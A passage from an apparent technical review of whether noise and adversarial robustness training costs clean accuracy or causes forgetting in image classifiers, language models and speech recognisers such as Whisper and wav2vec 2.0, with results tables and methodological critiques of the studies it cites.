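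Scarce data seems to be a bigger problem on CIFAR-10. Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise of σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise.

### Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took classifiers trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on the same images, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. They then tested the classifiers on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. For ResNet-50, accuracy on corrupted images peaked at a noise standard deviation of about 0.5. They reported clean accuracy for selected noise levels.

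| Network | σ in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Corrupted images, noise types excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original model | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Five levels, 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Inception v3 | Original model | 77.2 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Inception v3 | 0.4 | 78.1 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Inception v3 | 0.5 | 77.9 | 50.2 | 47.4 |

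In Rusak and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 gained about ten points on corrupted images and lost at most 0.2 points on clean ones. Their Inception v3 improved on both, whereas the version that Ford and colleagues trained from scratch with noise up to 0.4 lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean to protect clean accuracy, which probably helped. But the two studies also differ in how they sampled the noise level σ and in whether they started from a trained model, so we can't attribute the difference in clean accuracy to the clean images alone.

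The experiment is a weak test of forgetting, even though it started from trained models. The models were fine-tuned on the same photographs they had originally learned from, so the clean half of each batch constantly replayed their original training data. The experiment also had no control model fine-tuned only on clean images, since the zero-noise point in the results plot is the original model. The extra training alone may have raised Inception v3's clean accuracy and hidden a small loss from the noise.

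Another experiment does suggest that the classifier can forget noise patterns from earlier in training. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, and the classifier learned to withstand it. As the noise changed, they kept mixing in earlier patterns. The classifier scored 51.1% on corrupted images with this rehearsal and 48.9% without it. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0% with rehearsal and 75.7% without.

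### Noise in part of the image

Another way to keep clean content in training is to add noise to only part of each image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a randomly placed square. With a very large square, this becomes ordinary Gaussian noise on the whole image. With very strong noise, it comes close to Cutout, an older method that blanks out a square and tends to improve clean accuracy.

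Lopes and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. The corruption errors below are relative to those of an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and lower is better.

| Network and data | Training noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 96.2 | 1.00 |
| | Whole image | 94.1 | 0.89 |
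| | Patch | 96.6 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 76.4 | 1.00 |
| | Whole image | 75.6 | 0.90 |
| | Patch | 76.0 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | None | 78.6 | 0.88 |
| | Whole image, σ up to 0.1 | 78.7 | 0.80 |
| | Whole image, σ up to 0.2 | 78.1 | 0.78 |
| | Patch | 78.7 | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, patch noise caused no loss of clean accuracy, although it was up to ten times as strong as the whole-image noise. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 still lost 0.4 points with patch noise, half as much as with whole-image noise. The much larger ResNet-200 lost nothing, which suggests that model capacity affects the loss. For each method, Lopes and colleagues looked for the most robust setting that kept clean test accuracy above a chosen minimum, so the results may slightly understate the loss of clean accuracy.

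Patch noise also helped models detect objects in photographs. On clean images, whole-image noise lowered a standard detection score from 33.2 to 29.3, while patch noise raised it to 34.2. On noisy images, both methods scored 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training.

Lopes and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks handle fine detail. A network trained on whole-image noise learns to filter out detail in its first layers, including some that would help it classify clean images. Patch noise leaves part of the image intact, so the network can still use detail there while learning not to depend on it too much. Their evidence comes from test images with everything except fine detail removed. On these images, networks trained on patch noise did about as well as ordinary ones, and networks trained on whole-image noise did much worse.

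### Losses on fog and contrast

Training on noise can make a model less accurate on images with other corruptions. Ford and colleagues compared four versions of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, again trained from scratch. Shot noise in this table is random grain like the grain in photographs taken in poor light.

| Training | Average over corruptions (%) | Shot noise (%) | Most severe fog (%) | Most severe contrast change (%) |
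|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 38.0 | 19.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 24.0 | 18.0 |

Average accuracy over corruptions can hide large losses on individual ones. The adversarially trained model was more accurate on average but lost 30 percentage points on severe contrast change. The models trained with Gaussian noise did even worse on it, with 18% accuracy, when guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

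Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern by the frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are edges and fine texture. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies and so obscures the fine detail. A model trained on such noise learns to rely on low frequencies, the ones that fog and contrast changes alter most.

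A small invented example shows how this can produce all three effects. Suppose a classifier has one coarse feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, and one fine feature with mean $0.1y$ and variance 0.01, where $y$ is again the label. The two are equally informative on clean inputs, and the best linear classifier gives the fine feature ten times the weight of the coarse one to make up for its smaller scale. Adding independent noise with σ = 0.3 to both barely affects the coarse feature but makes the variance of the fine one ten times as large, so the best weights for the noisy inputs are almost equal.

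| Classifier (invented example) | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Coarse signal wiped out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 92.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| Best for noisy inputs | 86.5 | 84.3 | 54.3 |

The second classifier is more accurate on noisy inputs and less accurate on clean ones because it relies less on the fine feature. It also does much worse when something like fog removes the coarse signal. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, independent noise had no such effect because all the weak features had the same scale and the noise left their relative weights unchanged.

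Yin and colleagues tested their explanation on real networks. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones. At high frequencies the order reversed. They also trained a model on images filtered to remove high frequencies. Like the noise-trained and adversarially trained models, it did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. Since the filter added no noise, this is good evidence that relying on low frequencies is enough to cause the pattern.

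The same explanation fits the loss of clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet model on fine detail that is almost invisible to people, and it was still about 50% accurate. A model that ignores such detail therefore loses useful information. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also reports that removing high-frequency features considerably lowers performance on clean images.

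However, a model can be robust to certain frequencies without being robust to a corruption that contains them. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same frequencies as fog. The model became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

How the test images are stored also affects the measured loss. The public ImageNet benchmark consists of compressed files. Ford and colleagues found that their noise-trained model scored 57% on images with severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly, but only 10% on the compressed files, which look almost the same to a person. Training on noise lowered average accuracy on contrast changes from 45.2% to 39.0% when they added the corruptions directly, but made almost no difference on the compressed files (35.9% and 35.8%). Rusak and colleagues used the compressed files,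 which may be one reason their fine-tuned ResNet-50 showed no loss on contrast and lost only about two points on fog.

Adversarial training still caused losses on the compressed files. Rusak and colleagues tested a published, adversarially trained ResNet-152 on them. It scored 4.6% on fog and 9.3% on contrast changes, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for the ordinary version. Its average over all corruptions was also ten points lower, whereas adversarial training raised the average on CIFAR-10.

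### Adapting to a corruption and returning to clean images

Test-time adaptation updates some of a classifier's parameters while it is in use, using the unlabeled images it receives. When those images are corrupted, this is a form of robustness fine-tuning. A common method called Tent adjusts the layers that rescale signals inside the network so that its predictions become more confident. In the experiments in *AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026), Tent lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 43.5% to 18.5%.

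Researchers can also test forgetting more directly by letting a model adapt to one corruption, giving it clean images again, and comparing its accuracy with what it was before. In *DARDA*, Rifat, Ashdown and Restuccia (2024) ran models through four corruptions in two orders and gave them five batches of clean images after each corruption. RoTTA, the best of the existing methods they tested, lost up to 22% of accuracy on clean images after adapting to speckle noise. Errors were higher after severe corruptions, such as blur, than after milder ones. They identify the images as CIFAR-10 in the text but as CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, in the figure caption.

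The order of the images may also have contributed to this loss. They arrived in long runs of similar classes, which can disrupt adaptation even without noise. Separating this effect from that of the corruption would require a control model adapted to clean images in the same order.

*SloMo-Fast* (2025) tracked the loss over a longer series of corruptions. It defines forgetting as a model's best earlier accuracy on a domain minus its current accuracy there. Tent and two other methods lost more and more accuracy on the initial domain as they adapted to new ones. One version of the paper's own method forgot most slowly.

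According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), the usual score for classification is the average error over all corruptions at the highest severity. This score doesn't include accuracy on clean images, so a method can do well on it and still lose accuracy on them.

Adaptation can also fail on the corrupted images themselves. Kim and colleagues ran Tent on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with different step sizes and batch sizes. Its error was 35.3% with small steps and batches of 128 images, but rose to 98.5%, close to random guessing, with steps ten times as large and batches of four. Low clean accuracy after such a collapse results from bad settings.

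Even when adaptation works, accuracy on clean images can drop without the model losing what it learned. Many methods update running averages that the network uses to rescale its activations. After a run of foggy images, the averages fit those images, and this alone may cause errors on the first clean images that follow. Recomputing the averages on clean images, with all other parameters fixed, would show how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered this way.

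## Experiments with noisy text and speech

Noise in a photograph slightly changes the pixel values but leaves the grid of pixels intact. In text, one wrong letter can change several of the tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model processes. Most of the text and speech experiments also start from an already trained model, unlike most of the image experiments, so forgetting may explain a loss of accuracy on clean data.

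### How one wrong letter changes several tokens

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. Suppose it stores "weather" as a single token. If someone types "weathrr", which isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into pieces, perhaps "we", "ath" and "rr". The model has learned what the token for "weather" means, but these pieces carry very little of that meaning.

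Tao and colleagues found that altering one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. At a noise level of 10%, character noise caused changes amounting to 66–86% of the length of the token sequence, compared with 9–11% for deleted words. Part of this gap arises because character noise affects more words, regardless of the tokenizer. If one character in ten is wrong, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error, whereas deleting 10% of words affects only one word in ten.

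A model that reads single characters doesn't have this splitting problem. Tao and colleagues trained one such model and three ordinary ones on the same clean sentence pairs. With 10% character noise, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean score, while the others kept 49–55% of theirs. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on typos therefore has to teach it to connect many unfamiliar fragments with words it has already learned.

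Making models larger has not solved the problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost 7.1 to 9.4 points.

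### Two ways of training on typos

Tao and colleagues tried two ways of making language models resistant to typos, with very different results. One experiment trained the last four layers on pairs of clean and noisy text at a learning rate, or step size, of 10⁻⁵, and ended in collapse. At a tenth of that rate, accuracy under noise rose by only 5–8 points on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

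Random guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy on these tasks, so accuracy near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form. It may still have been able to do the tasks. Training it briefly on clean data would test this, because a model that had kept this ability should recover quickly.

The collapsed models even looked more robust on one measure. Tao and colleagues compared each model's next-token predictions on clean and noisy text and counted similar predictions as robustness, so a model that produces the same nonsense for every input would get a perfect score. Nine models became much more robust on this measure after further training on character noise, but we can't tell how useful that was without their task accuracy.

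The other method added character noise to some of the prompts in instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good answers. The model had to give the same answer as for the clean prompt. A control model had the same training without noise. The accuracies below are in per cent, and AG News tests how well a model sorts news items into four topics.

| Model and task | Prompts in training | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
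|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AG News | Clean | 67 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
| | Some noisy | 68 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | Clean | 90 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| | Some noisy | 87 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AG News | Clean | 76 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| | Some noisy | 72 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SST-2 | Clean | 91 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| | Some noisy | 91 | 88 | 77 | 74 |

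The best result is a gain of 19 points on SST-2 at 30% noise, with no loss of clean accuracy. But in the two comparisons where training with noise lowered clean accuracy, it also lowered accuracy at 10% and 20% noise, and the models did better than their controls only at 30%. Differences of about two points may be due to chance, since one control model scored 76%, 78%, 76% and 78% as the noise rose from zero to 15%.

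Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the largest gain in Tao and colleagues' experiments, although it had already been through instruction tuning when they started. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that developers must build in robustness during training and can't add it afterwards.

The two methods differ in other ways that could explain the collapse. Instruction tuning changed either all the parameters or small additions throughout the network, rather than only the last four layers. It also included clean prompts and correct answers, so the model was penalised if it stopped answering properly. Tao and colleagues don't say what loss they used on the pairs of clean and noisy text. If it only rewarded similar outputs for the two versions, nothing would have kept those outputs useful.

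The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of two small models on noisy prompts at 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the rate at which the collapse occurred. Both models stayed within two points of their controls on clean prompts. The lack of correct answers in training seems a more likely cause, but nobody has tested it by changing one thing at a time.

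### How much of a sequence to corrupt

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, used a task with exact answers to measure how clean accuracy depends on the noise level. They trained a small transformer (4 million parameters) to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. After training on clean sequences, it predicted the next number correctly 99.9% of the time.

They then fine-tuned five copies of this model on sequences in which zeros replaced a fixed share of the numbers, between 10% and 90%. The copies still had to predict the original numbers. After fine-tuning, accuracy on clean sequences was 99.7% for the copy trained with 50% of the numbers replaced, 92.2% for the copy trained with 70% replaced and 60.0% for the copy trained with 90% replaced.

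The copy trained at 50% corruption was also the most robust. The original model's accuracy dropped to one half when 40% of the numbers were corrupted, while this copy's did not fall that far until 90% were corrupted. The copies trained at 70% and 90% corruption gained less robustness and lost more accuracy on clean data.

An unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness can't explain these losses. Tsipras and colleagues proved such a trade-off for a case where an attacked input of one class looks exactly like a clean input of the other. Here, zeros hardly ever occur in clean sequences, so a model can recognise a corrupted sequence and treat it differently. Garg and Beck found that a simple classifier could distinguish clean from corrupted sequences with high accuracy using the original model's internal activity. The small model may have lacked the capacity to learn both tasks, or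 fine-tuning may have made it forget how to continue clean sequences.

Forgetting is plausible because the fine-tuning data contained no clean sequences. The easiest way to continue a sequence with a constant step is to add the difference between the last two numbers to the last one. This requires two intact neighbours. With random corruption, two neighbours are both intact about 25% of the time at a noise level of 50%, 9% at 70% and 1% at 90%. The copy trained at 90% noise could almost never use this method and may have replaced it with a cruder one. Mixing clean sequences into the fine-tuning data would be a simple test of this explanation.

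Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger language model, on corrupted questions. They deleted words, replaced them with common words such as "the", scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences. Fine-tuning generally made the model more robust, most clearly when it had to find an answer in a passage. It helped less with multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, and no single noise level worked best in every case. Their account of these results doesn't mention accuracy on clean questions, so we learn little about whether fine-tuning reduced it.

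### Perturbed instructions

In a larger experiment, training on noisy text caused almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned two Qwen models and two Llama models on about 123,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They altered the instructions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words.

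The table gives scores on clean test questions for three of the models. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | 0% altered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 65.8 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama 8B, BBH | 64.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
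| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU | 75.8 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama 70B, BBH | 78.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Llama 70B, GSM8K | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 72B, BBH | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 72B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

Clean scores do not decline steadily as the share of altered instructions rises. The largest loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning is 2.1 points, for Llama 70B on GSM8K with half the instructions altered, and it almost disappears when all are altered. The BBH scores of Llama 8B vary by more than three points with no clear pattern, so small gains and losses on that test are weak evidence of a real effect.

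However, the models didn't become much more robust either. On MMLU questions with every instruction altered, fine-tuning on altered instructions raised accuracy by 1.4 points for Llama 70B, 0.5 for Llama 8B and 0.1 for Qwen 72B. A method that barely changes robustness may well leave clean accuracy unchanged, so these results don't show that a model can become much more robust without losing clean accuracy.

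The gain was larger for Qwen 7B on BBH with altered instructions. The model scored 54.9% before fine-tuning, 50.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 54.8% after fine-tuning with half the training instructions altered. The noise prevented the loss of robustness caused by ordinary fine-tuning but did not improve on the original model.

The noisy GSM8K scores seem unreliable. Qwen 7B scored about 80% on clean problems, under 13% when a quarter of the problems were altered, and about 45% when all of them were. More noise should not make the test easier. The pattern would make sense if the scoring gave credit only for correct answers to altered problems.

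Alajrami and colleagues also trained Llama 8B with the words of every instruction completely shuffled, and it did at least as well on the clean benchmarks as the version trained on normal instructions. They suggest that noise stops a model from relying on particular wording, and that the model may infer the task from the rest of the example. The second suggestion probably explains much of the result. They shuffled only the instruction, so a model could often learn from the accompanying text and the answer without understanding the instruction.

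### Noisy prompts for code models

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks whose descriptions contained typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences. They compared the original models, versions fine-tuned on clean descriptions and versions fine-tuned on noisy ones. The scores are the average share of programs that passed all their tests.

| Test descriptions | Original (%) | Clean-tuned (%) | Noise-tuned (%) |
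|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26.1 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| Noisy | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

Almost all the gain in robustness came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised accuracy on noisy descriptions by 20.1 points. Training on noise added only half a point and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The relative drop in accuracy from clean to noisy descriptions, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, fell from 12.8% to 8.2%, but this measure improves when clean accuracy falls. On average, noise training narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy by 1.5 points, one of which came from the loss on clean descriptions.

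Results also varied among the models in the average. CodeLlama-7B gained 3.9 points on noisy descriptions and lost 2.4 on clean ones, while DeepSeek-Coder lost 2.8 points on noisy descriptions and 1.5 on clean ones. The clean test had only 161 problems, so one point corresponds to fewer than two problems.

StarCoderBase-1B, one of the smallest models, had a clean accuracy of 21.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. This fell to 17.9% after training on character noise, 17.1% after training on word changes, and 20.2% after training on a mix of all noise types. Training on one kind of noise may therefore reduce clean accuracy more than training on a mix.

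Liu and colleagues also varied the share of noisy descriptions. Clean accuracy fell by less than five points as the share rose from zero to 100%, and the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness was at 50–70%. They then kept the share at 60% and cut the training data to a half or a quarter, which lowered clean accuracy by 15–25% on average. This fits the theory that robust training needs more examples, but having less data may also hurt ordinary fine-tuning, and they report no control at the smaller sizes.

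### Low-rank updates, short training and mild noise

Alajrami and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) or a memory-saving version of it, which restricts how fine-tuning can change the model. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is 16, $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. This limits how training can change the model, which might protect its earlier abilities.

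The available comparisons don't clearly show that LoRA protects clean accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the noise lowered the clean accuracy of the two fully fine-tuned models by 1.1 and 1.5 points, while the LoRA results ranged from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 2.4. Tao and colleagues used LoRA for the larger of their two models, and it lost 4 points on AG News. The models and settings differ too much for a proper test, but LoRA clearly doesn't always preserve clean accuracy.

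Short training may also limit the loss of accuracy. Alajrami and colleagues trained for one pass over their data and Liu and colleagues mostly for two, while Garg and Beck allowed up to 100. Training for fewer passes gives a model less opportunity to forget, but also less to become robust.

Mild noise is probably the most important of the three reasons. A shuffled instruction still leaves the model with an intact text, and a misspelled programming task usually still includes an intact function name and examples. Random noise is also milder than word substitutions that an attacker chooses to cause errors. In the number sequences, by contrast, noise at 90% removed most of the information the model needed. Nobody has yet varied noise severity, training length and the use of LoRA in one experiment, so we can't say how much each contributes.

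### Noise in the pretraining of speech recognisers

The standard score for a speech recogniser is word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the recogniser outputs "turn lights of", one of the four words is missing and another is wrong, so the word error rate is 50%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough extra words.

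Researchers usually give the strength of the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 5 dB it has about three times the power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

wav2vec 2.0 first learns from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and then learns to write words from a smaller set of transcribed recordings. *wav2vec-Switch* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) added music and other sounds to the first stage and used clean recordings in the second. The results are word error rates in per cent on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, without a separate language model to correct the output.

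| Pretraining | Clean, easier speech | Clean, harder speech | Noisy, easier speech | Noisy, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 5.9 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 33.1 |
| With noise | 6.1 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 19.8 |
| With noise and matched predictions | 5.8 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 18.4 |

Adding noise to the training data nearly halved the error on noisy speech but raised the error on clean speech by 0.2 and 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues then trained the model to predict features of the clean recording from the noisy one, and vice versa. This avoided most of the loss on clean speech and made the model even more robust.

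This experiment is good evidence that training with noise need not reduce accuracy much, but it doesn't test robustness fine-tuning, because the model learned from clean and noisy speech together from the start and then trained further on clean transcribed recordings. *HuBERT-VIC* (2025) describes the same order, with noise in pretraining and then training on 100 hours of clean transcribed speech.

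The gains were also much smaller for kinds of noise that the model hadn't trained on. With other people's speech in the background at 5–10 dB, the model pretrained with music and noise still had a word error rate of 25.7% on the easier recordings, compared with 8.2% for noise it had trained on.

### Noise training of Whisper in Javanese and Sundanese

*ASR Under Noise* (Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues, 2025) is a clearer test of robustness fine-tuning. The researchers adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to two Indonesian languages. Whisper was trained on a large collection of transcribed recordings in many languages but performs poorly on these two. They fine-tuned four sizes of the model on about 60 hours of speech per language, either clean or mixed with background sounds such as traffic and chatter. The test noise consisted of types of sound that were not in the training data.

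The tests included the original model and a control fine-tuned on clean data, so we can separate the effect of learning the language from that of the noise. All results are word error rates in per cent.

| Language and model | Original, clean speech | Clean-tuned, clean speech | Noise-tuned, clean speech | Clean-tuned, heavy noise | Noise-tuned, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese, Tiny | 128.6 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 133.5 | 106.5 |
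| Javanese, Medium | 92.1 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 225.4 | 111.9 |
| Javanese, Large | 74.6 | 21.1 | 22.5 | 100.8 | 115.0 |
| Javanese, Turbo | 67.1 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 134.2 | 153.7 |
| Sundanese, Tiny | 116.8 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 413.6 | 201.8 |
| Sundanese, Medium | 83.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 199.1 | 56.2 |
| Sundanese, Large | 78.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |
| Sundanese, Turbo | 73.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 160.4 | 65.4 |

Noise training raised the error on clean speech in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. The smallest model had the largest increase in both languages. For the Medium model in Sundanese, an increase of 1.4 points meant about a third more errors. Every noise-tuned model still made far fewer errors on clean speech than the original, so the increase appears only in comparison with the control.

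Six of the eight models improved in heavy noise, and in Sundanese the error fell by about half or more. The other two, Large and Turbo in Javanese, got worse both on clean speech and in heavy noise. These two results contradict Pranida and colleagues' description of the method as consistently better in heavy noise.

The noise-tuned models seem to have trained only on noisy recordings, so some of the loss may come from the lack of clean ones. Pranida and colleagues also tried SpecAugment, which hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency in clean recordings. The error on clean speech stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, and the error in heavy noise fell in six. But the improvements in Sundanese were much smaller than with real background sounds, so the smaller loss of accuracy on clean speech came with less robustness.

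### Gains on ordinary speech in Pashto

Adding noise during training can also improve a recogniser's accuracy on ordinary recordings. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) compares two versions of a small Whisper model, both fine-tuned on about 113 hours of Pashto. Changing the speed of the training recordings and adding noise to them lowered the word error rate on the ordinary test set from 34.4% to 27.1%. The paper attributes the improvement to less overfitting to the speakers in the training data.

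This doesn't show that noise alone helps, because the speed changes may account for some or all of the gain. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Another version without noise or speed changes, trained with a higher learning rate and different batch settings, reached 28.6%, only 1.5 points worse than the version with noise and speed changes. Using identical settings for both methods can favour the one they suit better, so a control model should have its own well-chosen learning rate.

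### Adapting to noisy classrooms

Studies of speech recognition in noisy places often change many things besides the noise. Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2024), in *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0*, continued the pretraining of wav2vec 2.0 on 5,235 hours of classroom recordings before fine-tuning it on transcribed lessons. The extra pretraining lowered the word error rate on one set of mathematics classes from 28.0% to 17.7%. Fine-tuning a Whisper model on lessons from the same set lowered its error rate from 24.5% to 19.1%.

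These are large gains in a noisy setting, but the recordings also contain children's voices and the vocabulary of mathematics lessons, and were made with distant microphones. The models may have improved by adapting to any of these. Attia and colleagues did not test the models on clean adult speech, so their results can't show whether the models lost accuracy elsewhere.

### Losses that a clean English test misses

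Whisper sometimes writes words when nobody is speaking. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a way to reduce these errors by fine-tuning only three of the model's attention heads, the components that select which parts of the input to use. This reduced the share of city sounds for which Whisper invented text from 99.97% to 15.51%. It raised word error rate on the two LibriSpeech tests by only 0.07 and 0.06 points.

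A stable score on LibriSpeech is weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports many attempts to reduce hallucination, almost all of which kept a word error rate of 3.4–3.7% on LibriSpeech. But all 24 fine-tuned models did worse than the original on FLEURS, a test set of read speech in many languages. The best had an error rate of 38.1%, compared with 30.5% before fine-tuning.

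The training data also affected whether LoRA was stable. One run left the model with a word error rate of 98.5% on LibriSpeech, while the same configuration on a fuller training set gave 4.0%. There was no control model fine-tuned on ordinary speech, so we can't tell how much of the loss of accuracy on FLEURS came from training the model not to invent text and how much came from fine-tuning in general.

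Ordinary fine-tuning can make Whisper worse at recognizing silence. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a model adapted with LoRA, without any noise training. On silent recordings, the original model gave the "no speech" marker a probability of over 90%, while the adapted model gave it only 8.8%. The training clips began with a median of 0.04 seconds of silence, which gave the model little training in recognizing it. The test clips began with an average of 1.92 seconds of silence, which the adapted model filled with common phrases from its training data. A version also trained to imitate the original model invented no text in 5,750 test recordings.

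Some developers now plan for such losses from the start. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning for robustness in one pass through the data, using a clean and a distorted version of every recording, and then averaging the new parameters with the old ones. The distortions are combined at random, and the stated probabilities imply that about 22% of the "distorted" versions have none, so the model trains on even more clean speech.

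## Before-and-after tests of adversarially fine-tuned language and image models

Adversarial fine-tuning has lowered the clean accuracy of language models by as much as 15 points, far more than most of the random typos and word changes described above did. In 2021, Dong and colleagues studied BERT and RoBERTa, which learn in pretraining to fill in words hidden from a text, and attributed the loss to catastrophic forgetting. Other researchers have since run before-and-after tests on CLIP. It can classify many kinds of images before any fine-tuning, so they can measure how much of that ability it loses.

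### The case for forgetting in BERT and RoBERTa

All fine-tuning moves a model away from its pretrained state. Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning moves it further, because the altered texts differ from those in pretraining and take more steps to train on. They add that retaining pretrained knowledge matters most for a robust model, since general knowledge of language helps it recognise the same meaning in different words.

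Dong and colleagues' direct evidence is the growing parameter distance described earlier, which doesn't show that the models lost an ability. They tested the models only on the newly learned task, not on other kinds of text or the word-filling task from pretraining.

If the movement of the parameters caused the loss of accuracy, keeping them close to their pretrained values should reduce it. Dong and colleagues tried adding a penalty for moving away from those values and, separately, Mixout, which resets each parameter to its pretrained value with a fixed probability at every step. On SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by about a point in both models, and Mixout hardly changed it. Results were mixed on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Dong and colleagues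 chose the settings that gave the best robust accuracy, so other settings might have protected clean accuracy better.

### RIFT

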